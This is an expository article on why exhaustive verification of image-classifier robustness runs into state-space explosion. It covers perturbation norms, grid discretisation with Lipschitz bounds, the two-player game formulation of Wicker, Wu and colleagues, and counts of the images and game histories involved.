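# State-space explosion in the exhaustive verification of neural network robustness

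## What it means to check every perturbed image

Neural network verification means trying to prove what a trained network will do, whereas testing can only sample its behaviour. One property that verifiers try to prove is robustness. An image classifier is robust at a photograph if no small change to the photograph changes the class the classifier assigns. The most direct proof is to generate every slightly changed photograph and run the classifier on each one. This works for a small enough image, but each additional pixel multiplies the number of changed photographs. Engineers who check hardware and software exhaustively have long called this kind of growth state-space explosion.

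### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of n numbers and returns one score for each class. The numbers record brightness: a grey-scale pixel contributes one, and a colour pixel contributes three, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale each number, or input dimension, to lie between 0 and 1, which makes an image a point in the n-dimensional cube [0, 1]^n. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, write N(α, c) for the score, read as a probability, that network N gives to class c on image α, and N(α) for the class with the highest score.

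An adversarial example is a perturbed image, within a set distance d of the original (the perturbation budget), that the network puts in a different class. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) tested the winning entry in a contest to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera pictures of 112 × 112 pixels. Changing a single pixel in a picture of a red light made the network classify it as green, with 90% confidence.

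The formal definition compares the network's answer on a perturbed image with its answer on the original, not with what the picture shows. If the network was wrong about the original, a perturbed image that it gets right therefore also counts as an adversarial example. For the same reason, the budget d has to be small, because a large enough d includes pictures of other things, for which the network should change its answer. A verifier can also check a narrower, targeted property, which is whether the network assigns any image within the budget to one particular wrong class, such as green for a red light.

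### Measuring the size of a change

Four distances are in common use. Suppose that a perturbation raises one dimension by 0.3, raises another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone.

- L0 counts the dimensions that differ, so the distance is 2, however large the two changes are.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squares: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
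- L∞, or L-infinity, is the largest single change: 0.4.

The choice of distance affects which perturbed images must be checked. Brightening every pixel of a 28 × 28 grey-scale image by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1, an L2 distance of 2.8, an L1 distance of 78.4 and an L0 distance of 784. Switching one pixel of the same image from black to white gives a distance of 1 on all four measures. An L∞ budget of 0.1 therefore allows the overall brightening but excludes the single white pixel, while an L2 budget of 1 does the reverse. A claim of robustness means little unless it states the distance and the budget. Wicker and colleagues concede that a distance should ideally reflect how similar two images look to a person, but that researchers use these four in practice.

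L0 distances can be hard to compare because some authors count changed pixels and others count changed dimensions. When Wicker and colleagues compared their results on small colour images with those of an earlier attack, they warned that the attack's average of 5.8 changed pixels could mean anywhere from 5.8 to 17.4 changed dimensions.

### Robustness at one image and the maximum safe radius

A network is robust at an image, for a budget d, if no adversarial example lies within distance d of that image. Wu and colleagues call this property by its established name, pointwise robustness. A proof for one image does not carry over to another. Averaging over a set of test images gives a figure for the whole network, but each image needs its own check.

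The maximum safe radius is the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, so it expresses robustness as a number instead of a yes or no. If that distance is 0.8 in the L2 norm, the network is robust at that image for a budget of 0.5 but not for a budget of 0.8. If there is no adversarial example within the budget d, Wu and colleagues set the radius to a value just above d, which means only that any adversarial example is farther away than d.

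A lower bound on the maximum safe radius is much harder to establish than an upper bound. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound. Wu and colleagues show a traffic sign whose class flips from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" after a perturbation of L2 distance 0.88, so that sign's maximum safe radius is at most 0.88, though it could be 0.1. To show that it is at least 0.5, one has to show that no perturbed image closer than 0.5 changes the class. An attack that fails to find such an image, even after a long search, does not prove that none exists, which is why exhaustive checking is worth taking seriously.

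### Existence and probability

Whether any adversarial example exists within the budget is a different question from how likely the network is to misclassify a randomly perturbed image, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a budget allows 10^12 perturbed images and the network misclassifies exactly one of them. The network is not robust at the original image, even though the probability of misclassification is one in a trillion, which is excellent for many purposes. A tester who draws ten million of the perturbed images at random, each equally likely, has only about one chance in 100,000 of finding the misclassified one.

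An attacker will search for any image that the network misclassifies, so the relevant question is whether one exists. For sensor noise, it is more useful to ask how probable a misclassification is. Calculating that probability requires specifying the distribution of the random changes, and a different distribution can give a different answer for the same network and image. A proof that no adversarial example exists also shows that the probability is zero for any random change within the budget, but a test that finds no misclassifications does not prove that none exist.

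The explicit models in this literature can express both a search for adversarial examples and random choices. In the game that Wicker and colleagues define, one player can either help to find the nearest adversarial example or choose at random as "nature". The algorithms they describe as out of reach come from probabilistic verification, which checks systems that behave partly at random, so their remark is about computing probabilities.

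### Exact, ε-approximate, sound and complete

An exact method returns the true value, whether that value is a probability or a maximum safe radius. An ε-approximate method returns a number guaranteed to lie within ε of the true value. For example, if the true probability is 0.20 and ε is 0.01, the result falls between 0.19 and 0.21. An estimate from random samples with 99% confidence has a weaker guarantee, because about one such estimate in a hundred may miss by more than its stated margin.

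Soundness and completeness describe how a verifier answers a yes-or-no question, in this case whether an image is robust. A verifier is sound if, whenever it returns "robust", no adversarial example exists within the budget. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves robustness or finds an adversarial example. A program that returns "unknown" for every image is sound but useless. A program that tries random changes for an hour and then declares the image robust is not sound, although it may well be right most of the time. Completeness doesn't limit how long verification takes, so a complete verifier may need longer than anyone can wait.

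Wicker and colleagues describe their algorithm as sound and complete, but this holds only under a condition. A search can list only finitely many images, so theirs changes dimensions by a fixed step size, τ, and checks only grid images, which differ from the original by a whole number of steps in every dimension. An adversarial example could still lie between grid images. Ruling this out requires a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how much a score can change per unit of distance, and a step small enough relative to that constant. If the constant is wrong or the step is too large, the search is still sound for grid images but not for other images within the budget.

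The gaps between grid images do not matter in one case, when the step is 1/255 and the network receives only images from ordinary image files. These files store 256 levels per dimension, so the grid contains every image they can hold, and checking it covers every perturbed image the network can receive. However, this step requires checking more images than any coarser step would.

### State-space explosion

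Model checking has long been used to prove properties by visiting every possibility. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, developed the method independently in the early 1980s. A model checker works on a finite model of a circuit or program and a property that the model should have. *Computer-aided verification* (Clarke and Kurshan, 1996) describes the basic search. The checker generates every state that can follow the initial state, puts the new ones in a pool, expands each of them in the same way, and stops when the pool is empty. It then tests the property against the sequences of states in the finished model. If the property fails, the checker returns the offending sequence as a counterexample, which plays the same role as an adversarial example in a robustness check.

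Under reasonable restrictions, the time checking takes grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Clarke and Kurshan (1996) call this promise "at best elusive" because the model's size generally grows exponentially with the number of variables in the system, a phenomenon they say was already often termed state-space explosion. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) explain that n processes running side by side, each with m states, may have m^n states between them, and that an n-bit counter has 2^n states. They write that plain enumeration may be adequate for systems with about a million states.

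In the university lecture slides *Formal System Modeling*, Tripakis (2019) makes a comparison that carries over directly to images. Ten processes with ten states each give 10^10 combinations. Doubling the number of states per process gives 20^10, a little over ten trillion. Doubling the number of processes instead gives 10^20, about ten million times more, so the number of components matters more than the size of each.

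An image's components are its input dimensions, and a component's states are the values it may take. If each dimension can decrease by one step, stay the same or increase by one step (a one-step L∞ budget), one dimension gives 3 images, two give 9, ten give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion. A 28 × 28 grey-scale image gives 3^784, or about 10^374, though the true figure is somewhat lower because a dimension already at 0 cannot decrease. Allowing two steps each way raises the total to about 10^548. Doubling the number of dimensions, with one step each way, raises it to about 10^748.

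State-space explosion is in one respect worse for images than for programs, because each dimension of an image can change independently. The parts of a program constrain one another, so many combinations of their states never occur. Under an L∞ budget, every combination of allowed changes to an image produces a valid perturbed image. L0, L1 and L2 budgets rule out some combinations because they limit the total amount of change.

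Research in this field often uses three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs, which many networks process at 224 × 224 pixels.

| Collection | Size of one image | Pixels | Input dimensions (n) | Bits, at 8 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey-scale | 784 | 784 | 6,272 |
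| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, three channels | 1,024 | 3,072 | 24,576 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, three channels | 50,176 | 150,528 | 1,204,224 |

For comparison, Clarke and Kurshan use a program with 250 bits of data to show how quickly explicit models become too large to store.

A huge count does not by itself rule out exhaustive verification, though. From 1987 onwards, model checkers began to use one compact formula to represent a whole set of states, without storing each state separately. Clarke and colleagues report that this made it possible to verify some systems with more than 10^20 states, and that later refinements raised the figure above 10^120. The method works when the states are regular enough for the formula to stay small, which is often true of circuits and communication protocols but is not guaranteed. A huge count therefore rules out methods that must visit or store the states one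 at a time, but for other methods it is only a sign of possible difficulty.

The explicit treatment of image robustness came out of probabilistic model checking. Matthew Wicker, Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska did the initial work, and the 2018 paper, with Min Wu and Wenjie Ruan, extended it. They recast the search for the nearest adversarial example as a finite game in which two players take turns altering the image. Wicker and colleagues claimed that deciding whether an adversarial example exists takes only polynomial time in the size of the game, but that the game has too many states to solve by standard methods. They put the number at roughly 50000^100 for ImageNet images and 1000^20 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, too large for linear programming, value iteration or policy iteration, which usually solve such models exactly or to within ε.

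## Turning robustness into a finite game over images

A finite game needs a finite set of images, but any budget above zero allows infinitely many, because each input dimension can take any value in a range. Wicker and colleagues therefore restricted the game to grid images, and Wu and colleagues later refined the conditions on the grid and the rules of the game.

### The grid

If the step size τ is 0.1 and a dimension of the original image has the value 0.32, the grid allows 0.02, 0.12, 0.22 and so on up to 0.92 in that dimension.

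To find out how far an image can be from the nearest grid image, round each of its dimensions to the closest grid value. No dimension moves by more than τ/2. Wu and colleagues write the resulting limit as ½d(k, τ), where k names the distance in use (1, 2 or ∞) and

d(k, τ) = (nτ^k)^(1/k).

In a grid with n dimensions and step τ, the diagonal of one cell is nτ for L1, τ√n for L2 and τ for L∞. With two dimensions and a step of 0.1, the L2 diagonal is about 0.14, and the centre of a cell is about 0.07 from each corner.

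In the 2017 paper, Wicker and colleagues had used a smaller limit. They assumed that every image lies within an L1 distance of τ/2 of some grid image, whatever the number of dimensions. That is true only in one dimension. In two dimensions, the centre of a cell is an L1 distance of τ from every corner, and in n dimensions the distance is nτ/2.

The 2018 version still has a small gap at the edge of the budget, because it includes only grid images inside the budget. Suppose there is one dimension, the step is 0.1 and the budget is 0.09. The original is then the only grid image inside the budget, but a perturbed image at distance 0.09 is more than half a step away from it. Including grid images up to a distance of d + ½d(k, τ) closes the gap. L0 is harder because rounding may alter every dimension slightly, and L0 counts each alteration in full. Wu and colleagues exclude it from their guarantee.

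### From grid images to the images between them

Lipschitz constants make it possible to cover the images between grid points. If the score for a class has Lipschitz constant ħ, moving a distance r from any image changes that score by at most ħ·r.

Suppose the network puts a grid image in class A, and let g be the confidence margin, meaning the score for A minus the next-highest score. On the way to a nearby image, the score for A can fall while the score for a rival B rises, so the margin can shrink at a rate of up to ħ_A + ħ_B. The class cannot change within a distance of g / (ħ_A + ħ_B). Every image in the cell around the grid image lies within ½d(k, τ) of it, so the grid image can vouch for all of them if

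d(k, τ) ≤ 2g / (ħ_A + ħ_B),

where B is the rival class with the largest constant. Wu and colleagues require this inequality at every grid image in the region, each with its own margin.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a single image. Dividing the margin by √2 times the whole network's Lipschitz constant gives an L2 distance within which no perturbation changes the class. One run of the network therefore proves that a small ball around the image is safe. The grid extends this by covering the budget with many such balls.

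The condition in the 2017 paper was τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ, where ℓ is the smallest difference between any two images in different classes in the confidence score for the first image's class. For real-valued inputs ℓ is zero, because two images on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close and so have almost equal scores. No positive step τ then satisfies the condition. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, but the smallest difference in a sample is generally larger than the true minimum, so using the estimate would allow a step that is too large. The later paper avoids this problem by using margins for individual grid images.

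### The step shrinks as images grow

For L2 the condition becomes τ ≤ 2g / ((ħ_A + ħ_B)√n), so the largest admissible step is proportional to 1/√n. For example, if the margin g is 0.5 and the constants ħ_A and ħ_B sum to 10 (both figures are invented), the diagonal d(2, τ) can be at most 0.1 for any image size, so the step must shrink as the image grows.

| Images | Input dimensions (n) | Largest admissible τ | As a fraction of one 8-bit level |
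|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.0036 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.0018 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.00026 | 0.07 |

All three steps are smaller than 1/255 (about 0.0039), the spacing between adjacent levels in an ordinary image file. For ImageNet images, the grid would need about fifteen steps per level.

Under L∞, the diagonal d(∞, τ) is τ and doesn't grow with n, but this may only move the difficulty into the network's constant. A change of r in every dimension is an L∞ distance of r but an L2 distance of r√n, so the L∞ constant can be up to √n times the L2 constant. Under L1, the diagonal grows with n instead of √n, but the constant is never larger than the L2 constant and may be much smaller.

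The constants are hard to determine. The simplest method multiplies the constants of the separate layers, which gives a valid but often very loose upper limit. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024, even if no perturbation doubles in size at every layer. Even the constants of standard components have been a source of error. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, has a constant of ½, where some earlier work had used 1. Using ½ in the product of layer constants doubles the admissible step.

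*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) presents a method for computing tighter limits. It notes that finding the exact constant is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case, and that the standard way of estimating it scales poorly with network size. The method breaks the calculation into smaller pieces and uses a constant that holds only in the region of interest, which is enough because a robustness check concerns only a small region.

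Overestimating the constant is safe but makes the grid larger. If the two constants summed to 1,000 instead of 10, the step for CIFAR-10 would fall from 0.0018 to 0.000018. Doubling the constant halves the step, which roughly doubles the number of values in each dimension and multiplies the number of grid images by about 2^n. Wu and colleagues write that the number of grid points is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, but their own inequality implies that it increases with the constant.

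### The error bound and where it applies

Under the condition above, Theorem 1 in the 2018 paper guarantees that the distance F to the nearest adversarial grid image exceeds the maximum safe radius M by at most ½d(k, τ). F cannot be smaller than M, because an adversarial grid image is an adversarial example. The nearest adversarial example is at distance M from the original image, and some grid image lies within ½d(k, τ) of it. That grid image must also be adversarial, because if it were correctly classified, the condition would rule out a class change so close to it. Its distance from the original, and therefore F, is at most M + ½d(k, τ).

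The argument is valid, but its condition is very restrictive. If the budget contains an adversarial grid image, a path of single grid steps leads to it from the original without leaving the budget, and somewhere along that path two neighbouring grid images must belong to different classes. In the CIFAR-10 example, each of them needs a margin of 0.5 in favour of its own class. The difference between the two scores would therefore have to change by 1 over a distance of 0.0018, but constants that sum to 10 allow a change of only 0.018, so at least one of the two images violates the condition. The same holds for any L1 or L2 grid with more than one dimension. Under L∞, both images can satisfy the condition only in the rare case of an exact tie halfway between them.

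So the condition can hold throughout the budget only when no grid image in it is adversarial. It can prove that a network is robust at an image, but when adversarial examples exist within the budget, it cannot give the maximum safe radius to within a known error, as the theorem seems to offer. In that case, the distance to the nearest adversarial grid image is still an upper limit on the radius, and the largest reduced budget in which every grid image passes the test is a lower limit. A finer step generally narrows the gap between these limits, but the gap can still be wider than ½d(k, τ).

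The error disappears if the network receives only ordinary 8-bit images, because a grid with a step of 1/255 contains them all. The finer grids in the table are needed only for inputs that can take values between the 256 levels. For those inputs, a step of 1/255 leaves large gaps, since an ImageNet-sized image can lie as far as 0.76 from the nearest grid image in L2 distance.

### The game

The players change the image through features, which are groups of input dimensions. Wicker and colleagues found features with SIFT, a computer-vision algorithm that detects distinctive spots in an image and needs no access to the classifier. Wu and colleagues divided all the image's dimensions into separate groups. In one version, they grouped dimensions by how strongly each affects the network's answer.

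In each round, player I picks a feature without changing the image. Player II then picks a dimension within that feature and raises or lowers it by τ, stopping at 0 or 1 if the step would go past either limit. The 2017 definition also lets player II change several dimensions of the feature at once, but any such change is equivalent to a series of single steps.

A state must therefore record the image, whose turn it is and, on player II's turn, the feature that player I just picked. The initial state is the original image with player I to move. After each change to the image, play stops if the network puts the new image in the target class or if the new image is farther than d from the original.

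The reward depends on the image at which play stops. In the 2018 game, it is the distance from the original image. If both players try to minimize it, the smallest reward they can achieve is the distance to the nearest adversarial grid image. If there is none within the budget, play ends just outside it, at a distance greater than d. In the 2017 game, the reward is one divided by the distance, so player I tries to maximize it. When the players choose at random, the reward of a position is the average over their choices, weighted by probability.

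Both papers use much coarser moves in some of their experiments. In the 2017 experiments, a move sets a whole pixel to its upper or lower limit. In the 2018 comparison with other attack programs, τ is 1, the full range of a dimension. Large moves suit an attack because they reach adversarial examples quickly, but they make the guarantee for images between grid images useless. With a step of 1, a perturbed MNIST image can be an L2 distance of 14 from the nearest grid image.

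### Cooperator, opponent or chance

The rules do not specify the players' goals, and the two papers set them differently. In the 2017 game, player I always looks for a nearby adversarial example and player II takes one of three roles. The 2018 paper drops the random player and has player I take one of two roles instead.

| Game | Player I | Player II | What the value measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicker and colleagues, cooperator | Seeks a near adversarial example | Helps | Distance to the nearest adversarial grid image |
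| Wicker and colleagues, opponent | Seeks a near adversarial example | Tries to keep it far away | What player I can force by choosing features alone |
| Wicker and colleagues, chance | Seeks a near adversarial example | Picks changes at random | Average reward when only the features are well chosen |
| Wu and colleagues, cooperative | Helps | Seeks a near adversarial example | Distance to the nearest adversarial grid image |
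| Wu and colleagues, competitive | Tries to keep it far away | Seeks a near adversarial example | How well the most robust features resist |

When the players cooperate, a single decision-maker could choose both the feature and the change, and the order of the changes would not affect the final image. The maximum safe radius on the grid can therefore be defined as the answer to a search problem, without a game. The two-player form is needed when the players have different goals. It also helps to guide a search, because a program can learn which features are worth changing.

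Game theory has standard names for these models. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) defines a stochastic game as one in which two players choose actions that determine the probability of each possible next state. In a turn-based game, only one player chooses in each state. If the same player chooses in every state, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), also known as a game against nature.

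By these definitions, the image game with a random player II is an MDP, because player I makes every decision and player II's random changes become part of the transition probabilities. When player II is a cooperator or an opponent, the rules involve no chance, since the chosen feature and change fully determine the next image. Such a game is still technically stochastic, with every transition probability equal to 0 or 1.

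Because the 2017 reward is one divided by the distance, it favours occasional very near adversarial examples when chance is involved. Suppose player I can choose between a sure adversarial example at a distance of 2 steps and an even gamble between distances of 1 and 9. The sure option gives a reward of 1/2. The gamble gives either 1 or 1/9, about 0.56 on average, so player I prefers it even though its average distance is 5. This may suit someone who studies attacks, but the expected reward is neither an average distance nor the probability of misclassification. Measuring that probability would require a reward of 1 for reaching the target class and 0 otherwise.

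### Strategies without memory

A strategy specifies what a player does after every possible history of play, and it may choose at random among several moves. A deterministic strategy always picks one move. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, so it makes the same choice at a given image regardless of how play got there. Both papers claim that player I needs only deterministic, memoryless strategies, meaning that no strategy with memory or randomness does better.

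Kiefer and colleagues cite a general result that supports the claim. In a turn-based game with finitely many states, a player who wants to maximise the probability of reaching a target always has an optimal strategy that is deterministic and memoryless. The 2017 image game uses a reward instead of a probability, but one can convert it by replacing each stopping position with a chance step that reaches the target with a probability proportional to the reward. Maximising the average reward is then the same as maximising the probability of reaching the target.

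Because the players take turns, neither gains by being unpredictable. Player I knows the current image when it picks a feature, and when player II moves, it already knows which feature player I has picked. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, both players move at once, so any definite choice loses to an opponent who predicts it.

The result shrinks the set of strategies an exact method has to consider. A memoryless strategy is a table with one move for each state, and a finite game has only finitely many such tables. A strategy with memory would need an entry for every history, and a game with finitely many images may still have infinitely many histories.

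### Does every play end?

Play can continue forever, although both papers state that "every infinite path has a finite prefix which can be terminated". This would mean that any sequence of moves eventually reaches the target class or leaves the budget. Wu and colleagues add, correctly, that fixed steps rule out an endless series of ever smaller changes. But moves can still alternately raise and lower one dimension by τ, and play never ends if neither of the two resulting images is in the target class or outside the budget. An even shorter loop occurs at the limits of the range, because raising a dimension that is already at 1 leaves the image unchanged.

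For the maximum safe radius, this flaw affects the wording more than the result. The shortest route to the nearest adversarial grid image never reverses a change, so two cooperating players have no reason to keep playing forever. The rules must still give endless play a value. If that value were 0 in the 2018 game, where both players want a small distance, endless play would score better than reaching any adversarial example, and the computed radius would be zero. Assigning endless play a distance greater than d solves the problem.

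An opponent has good reason to use these loops. Suppose player II reserves one dimension in each feature. Whenever player I picks a feature, player II raises that feature's reserved dimension if it is at its original value and restores it otherwise. With ten features and a step of 0.0018, the image never moves more than an L2 distance of 0.006 from the original. Unless some combination of these changes reaches the target class, player II can prolong the game forever, even if the network misclassifies many other images within the budget. The value of the game then depends mainly on a convention about endless play that the papers never state.

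It is easier to guarantee that the game ends when moves are random than when an opponent chooses them. If repeated random changes to any dimension can eventually take the image outside the budget, play ends with probability 1. Endless sequences remain possible, but their total probability is zero, so they do not affect the average.

There are two simple ways to make every play finite. One is to forbid reversals, so that a dimension above its original value can only rise and one below it can only fall. This requires no extra memory, because comparing the current image with the original shows which moves are legal. The nearest adversarial grid image remains reachable, but the game against an opponent changes because the opponent can no longer undo moves.

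The other is to set a limit of h moves, the depth of the game. Wicker and colleagues define h as the length of the longest path that has not yet stopped, but loops make such paths arbitrarily long, so somebody has to choose the limit. With a limit, the image alone may not show how many moves remain. A player might sensibly choose one pixel with five moves left and a different pixel with one move left, so either the state has to include the number of moves already made or the strategy has to keep count. Kiefer and colleagues call such a counter a special form of memory.

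### A two-pixel example

A toy version of the game is small enough to draw in full. An image has two pixels, x1 and x2, whose values are counted in steps and start at 0. Each move raises one pixel by 1, and two moves are allowed. The network's classification changes when x1 + 2·x2 is at least 3. Each pixel is its own feature and can only rise, so player II has no choice to make and one move covers both players' turns. The only limit on distance is the number of moves.

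The game graph has six images, with an asterisk for those that the network puts in the other class:

```
                (0,0)
               /     \
          (1,0)       (0,1)
         /     \     /     \
    (2,0)       (1,1)*      (0,2)*
```

A move to the left adds 1 to x1 and a move to the right adds 1 to x2. The original scores 0 on the network's formula, the images in the middle row score 1 and 2, and those in the bottom row score 2, 3 and 4. Because moves only add, x1 + x2 always equals the number of moves made, so the number remaining can be worked out from the image without a separate counter. For the same reason, a play can never return to an earlier image.

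The game tree describes the same moves but gives every sequence its own node, so it has seven nodes:

```
                     (0,0)
                /             \
          (1,0)                 (0,1)
         /     \               /     \
    (2,0)      (1,1)*     (1,1)*     (0,2)*
```

The image (1,1) appears twice, because one can raise x1 first or x2 first. A memoryless strategy would treat both copies the same way, since the order of the earlier moves doesn't affect what can happen after (1,1).

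The nearest adversarial example depends on the distance metric. Under L1, (1,1) and (0,2) are both at distance 2 from the original. Under L2, (1,1) is nearer, at distance √2, while (0,2) is still at distance 2. The same six images can also be used to ask a question about probability if the pixel at each move is picked by chance instead of by a player. Solving either version requires computing a value for each image in the graph, from the bottom row upwards.

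## How many images and game histories there are

The published estimate counts nodes in a game tree. If every position offers n moves and the game lasts h moves, the tree has 1 + n + n² + … + n^h nodes. When n is large, the last level contains almost all the nodes (99.9% for n = 1,000), so the total is close to n^h.

For ImageNet images, both papers take n to be about 50,000 and h to be about 100, so the tree has about 50,000^100, or 10^470, nodes. For smaller images, they take n to be 1,000 and h to be 20, which gives 10^60. The papers write these sizes as O(50000^100) and O(1000^20), but O-notation describes how a quantity grows and has no meaning for a fixed number, so the figures are best read as rough sizes. Both papers add that the true size depends on the image and on how hard it is to find an adversarial example.

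The 50,000 is roughly the number of pixels in a 224 × 224 image (50,176). But Wicker and colleagues' formula uses the number of input dimensions, which is three times as large (150,528). With that number, the formula gives about 10^518. The pixel count suits their experiments, where each move changes all three channels of one pixel together.

Both figures leave out the direction of each change. A player can set a pixel to its upper or lower limit, so there are 2n moves, and the two trees grow to about 10^500 and 10^66 nodes. In the 2017 game, several features can also contain the same pixel. The tree then has a separate branch for each feature the players could have used to reach that pixel, even though the resulting image is the same.

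### Histories and distinct images

Wicker and colleagues call n^h the number of states, but it is the number of nodes in the unfolded tree, as Wu and colleagues say. A state does not record the moves that led to it, so two histories that arrive at the same image end in the same state but at different nodes of the tree.

The two-pixel example had seven nodes and six images, a difference of one. The gap widens quickly in longer games. If each of two pixels can go up or down by one step, and neither reaches the end of its range, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 sequences of ten moves. Together, these sequences visit only 221 different images.

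Wu and colleagues use the same fact in one of their proofs. An image that differs from the original in h pixels can be produced by changing those pixels in any of h! orders, where h! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to h. To count images instead of histories, we count sets of pixels. There are C(n, h) = n! / (h!(n − h)!) ways to choose h pixels out of n. If each chosen pixel can go to either of two limits, each set has 2^h versions.

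| What is counted | 100 changes, 50,000 pixels | 20 changes, 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of pixels, n^h | 10^470 | 10^60 |
| Sets of pixels, C(n, h) | 10^312 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Sets with a direction for each pixel, 2^h · C(n, h) | 10^342 | 4 × 10^47 |

Images with fewer changed pixels add only about 0.1% to the ImageNet figure in the last row and about 1% to the other.

Merging the histories divides the ImageNet count by about 100!, or 10^158, and the smaller count by a little more than 20!, or 2.4 × 10^18. Even so, a computer that ran the network on a billion images per second would need about 10^31 years for the 4 × 10^47 small images. The 2017 paper therefore greatly overstates the number of states but correctly concludes that nobody can list them. The smaller count is, however, well below the 10^120 states that model checkers have handled by using compact formulas.

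The number of states is somewhat larger than the number of images. Each image has one state for player I's turn and one for player II's turn after each feature player I could have picked, so an image divided into ten features accounts for eleven states. In their proof of Theorem 5, Wu and colleagues say that the two players' turns only double the number. The difference does not affect their conclusion, because an image with n dimensions has at most n non-overlapping features, and a factor of at most n + 1 is negligible beside the number of images.

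Order matters at the ends of the range. If a dimension is at 1, raising it and then lowering it gives 1 − τ, while lowering it and then raising it gives 1. Stopping at the limit can also take an image off the grid. With a step of 0.1, a dimension at 0.92 rises to 1 and then falls to 0.9, which is not a whole number of steps from 0.92. The game can therefore reach more images than the grid contains, unless every original value lies a whole number of steps from both 0 and 1, as it does in ordinary 8-bit images when the step is 1/255.

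### Counting every grid image within a budget

Counting sets of pixels works for a game in which each pixel changes once, by a large amount. With small steps and a budget d, the relevant count is the number of grid images within distance d, which depends on the distance metric.

Under L∞, each dimension can move up to m steps in either direction, where m is d/τ rounded down. It therefore has 2m + 1 possible values, and the grid contains

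(2m + 1)^n images.

A common test for CIFAR-10 uses a perturbation budget of 8/255. With a step of 1/255, each dimension has 17 possible values, which gives 17^3072, or about 10^3780, images. The same budget gives about 10^185,217 images for ImageNet. These are upper limits because values must stay between 0 and 1. If every dimension of a CIFAR-10 image were at 0 or 1, each would have only nine possible values, and the count would fall to about 10^2931.

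Under L1 the dimensions share a single allowance of k steps, where k is again d/τ rounded down. To count the images, suppose that exactly i dimensions change. There are C(n, i) ways to choose them and 2^i ways to choose their directions. There are then C(k, i) ways to divide up to k steps among them so that each gets at least one. Adding over all possible values of i gives

Σ 2^i · C(n, i) · C(k, i), for i from 0 to the smaller of n and k.

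With two dimensions and two steps, the sum is 1 + 8 + 4 = 13. The terms count the original image, the eight images with one changed dimension and the four with both changed. This formula also ignores the ends of the range.

Even a very small L1 budget allows a huge number of images. For ImageNet, 100 steps of 1/255 give about 10^390 images, because the steps can fall on any of 150,528 dimensions. The total change is only 0.39, less than half the range of one colour channel.

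### What grows exponentially in what

State-space explosion is usually described as exponential growth. Each of these formulas has two variables, and whether it grows exponentially depends on which one is held fixed.

| Count | Growth when n is fixed | Growth when the other variable is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Histories, n^h | Exponential in h | Polynomial in n, of degree h |
| L∞ grid images, (2m + 1)^n | Polynomial in m, of degree n | Exponential in n |
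| L1 grid images, Σ 2^i · C(n, i) · C(k, i) | Polynomial in k, of degree n | Polynomial in n, of degree k |

For the tree with 1,000 pixels and 20 moves, doubling the number of pixels multiplies the tree's size by 2^20, about a million, while doubling the number of moves squares it, from 10^60 to 10^120. A tree of fixed depth therefore grows only polynomially as images get larger, but at a depth of 100 the polynomial has degree 100, so the tree still grows very quickly.

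Wu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that solving the game takes time polynomial in d/τ and exponential in n. Their proof uses the size of the grid, so the theorem concerns distinct images. The estimate n^h, which they give a few lines later, concerns histories. Both statements are true, even though the depth of the tree grows with d/τ and n^h is exponential in depth. In the two-pixel game with moves in both directions, for example, k steps allow 2k² + 2k + 1 images but 4^k histories.

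For L∞ the theorem matches the formula exactly, but the polynomial again has a very high degree. Raising the CIFAR-10 budget from 8/255 to 16/255 doubles d/τ and multiplies the number of images by about 10^885.

For L1 and L2, the count grows only polynomially in n if d/τ stays fixed, so exponential growth is just an upper bound. The L1 formula is symmetric in n and k, so it is polynomial in n for a fixed number of steps. L2 behaves similarly. If d/τ is 2, for example, the squares of the numbers of steps in each dimension can add up to at most 4, so at most four dimensions can change, and the count is a polynomial of degree 4 in n.

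But d/τ cannot stay fixed if the guarantee is to cover images between grid points. With the same margin and Lipschitz constants, larger images need a smaller step, in proportion to 1/n for L1 and 1/√n for L2. The number of steps in the budget then grows with n, and the number of grid images again grows exponentially. When k equals n, for example, each additional dimension multiplies the number of L1 grid images by a factor that approaches 5.83. The theorem therefore fairly describes a grid fine enough to prove something about every image in the budget, but it overstates the growth for a coarse grid with a fixed number of steps.

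### Moves that change many pixels

The estimate n^h also holds only if each move changes one pixel, but the 2017 definition lets player II raise or lower any set of dimensions together. A 28 × 28 MNIST image has 2^784 such sets, or about 10^236. A single move can therefore lead to far more images than the 10^60 estimated for twenty moves. Restricting player II to the chosen feature reduces the number, but a feature with 78 dimensions still has about 3 × 10^23 subsets.

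In their experiments, Wicker and colleagues restrict each move to one pixel, and their estimate is for this restricted game. Wu and colleagues allow each move to change only one dimension by a single step, so there are at most 2n moves from any image.

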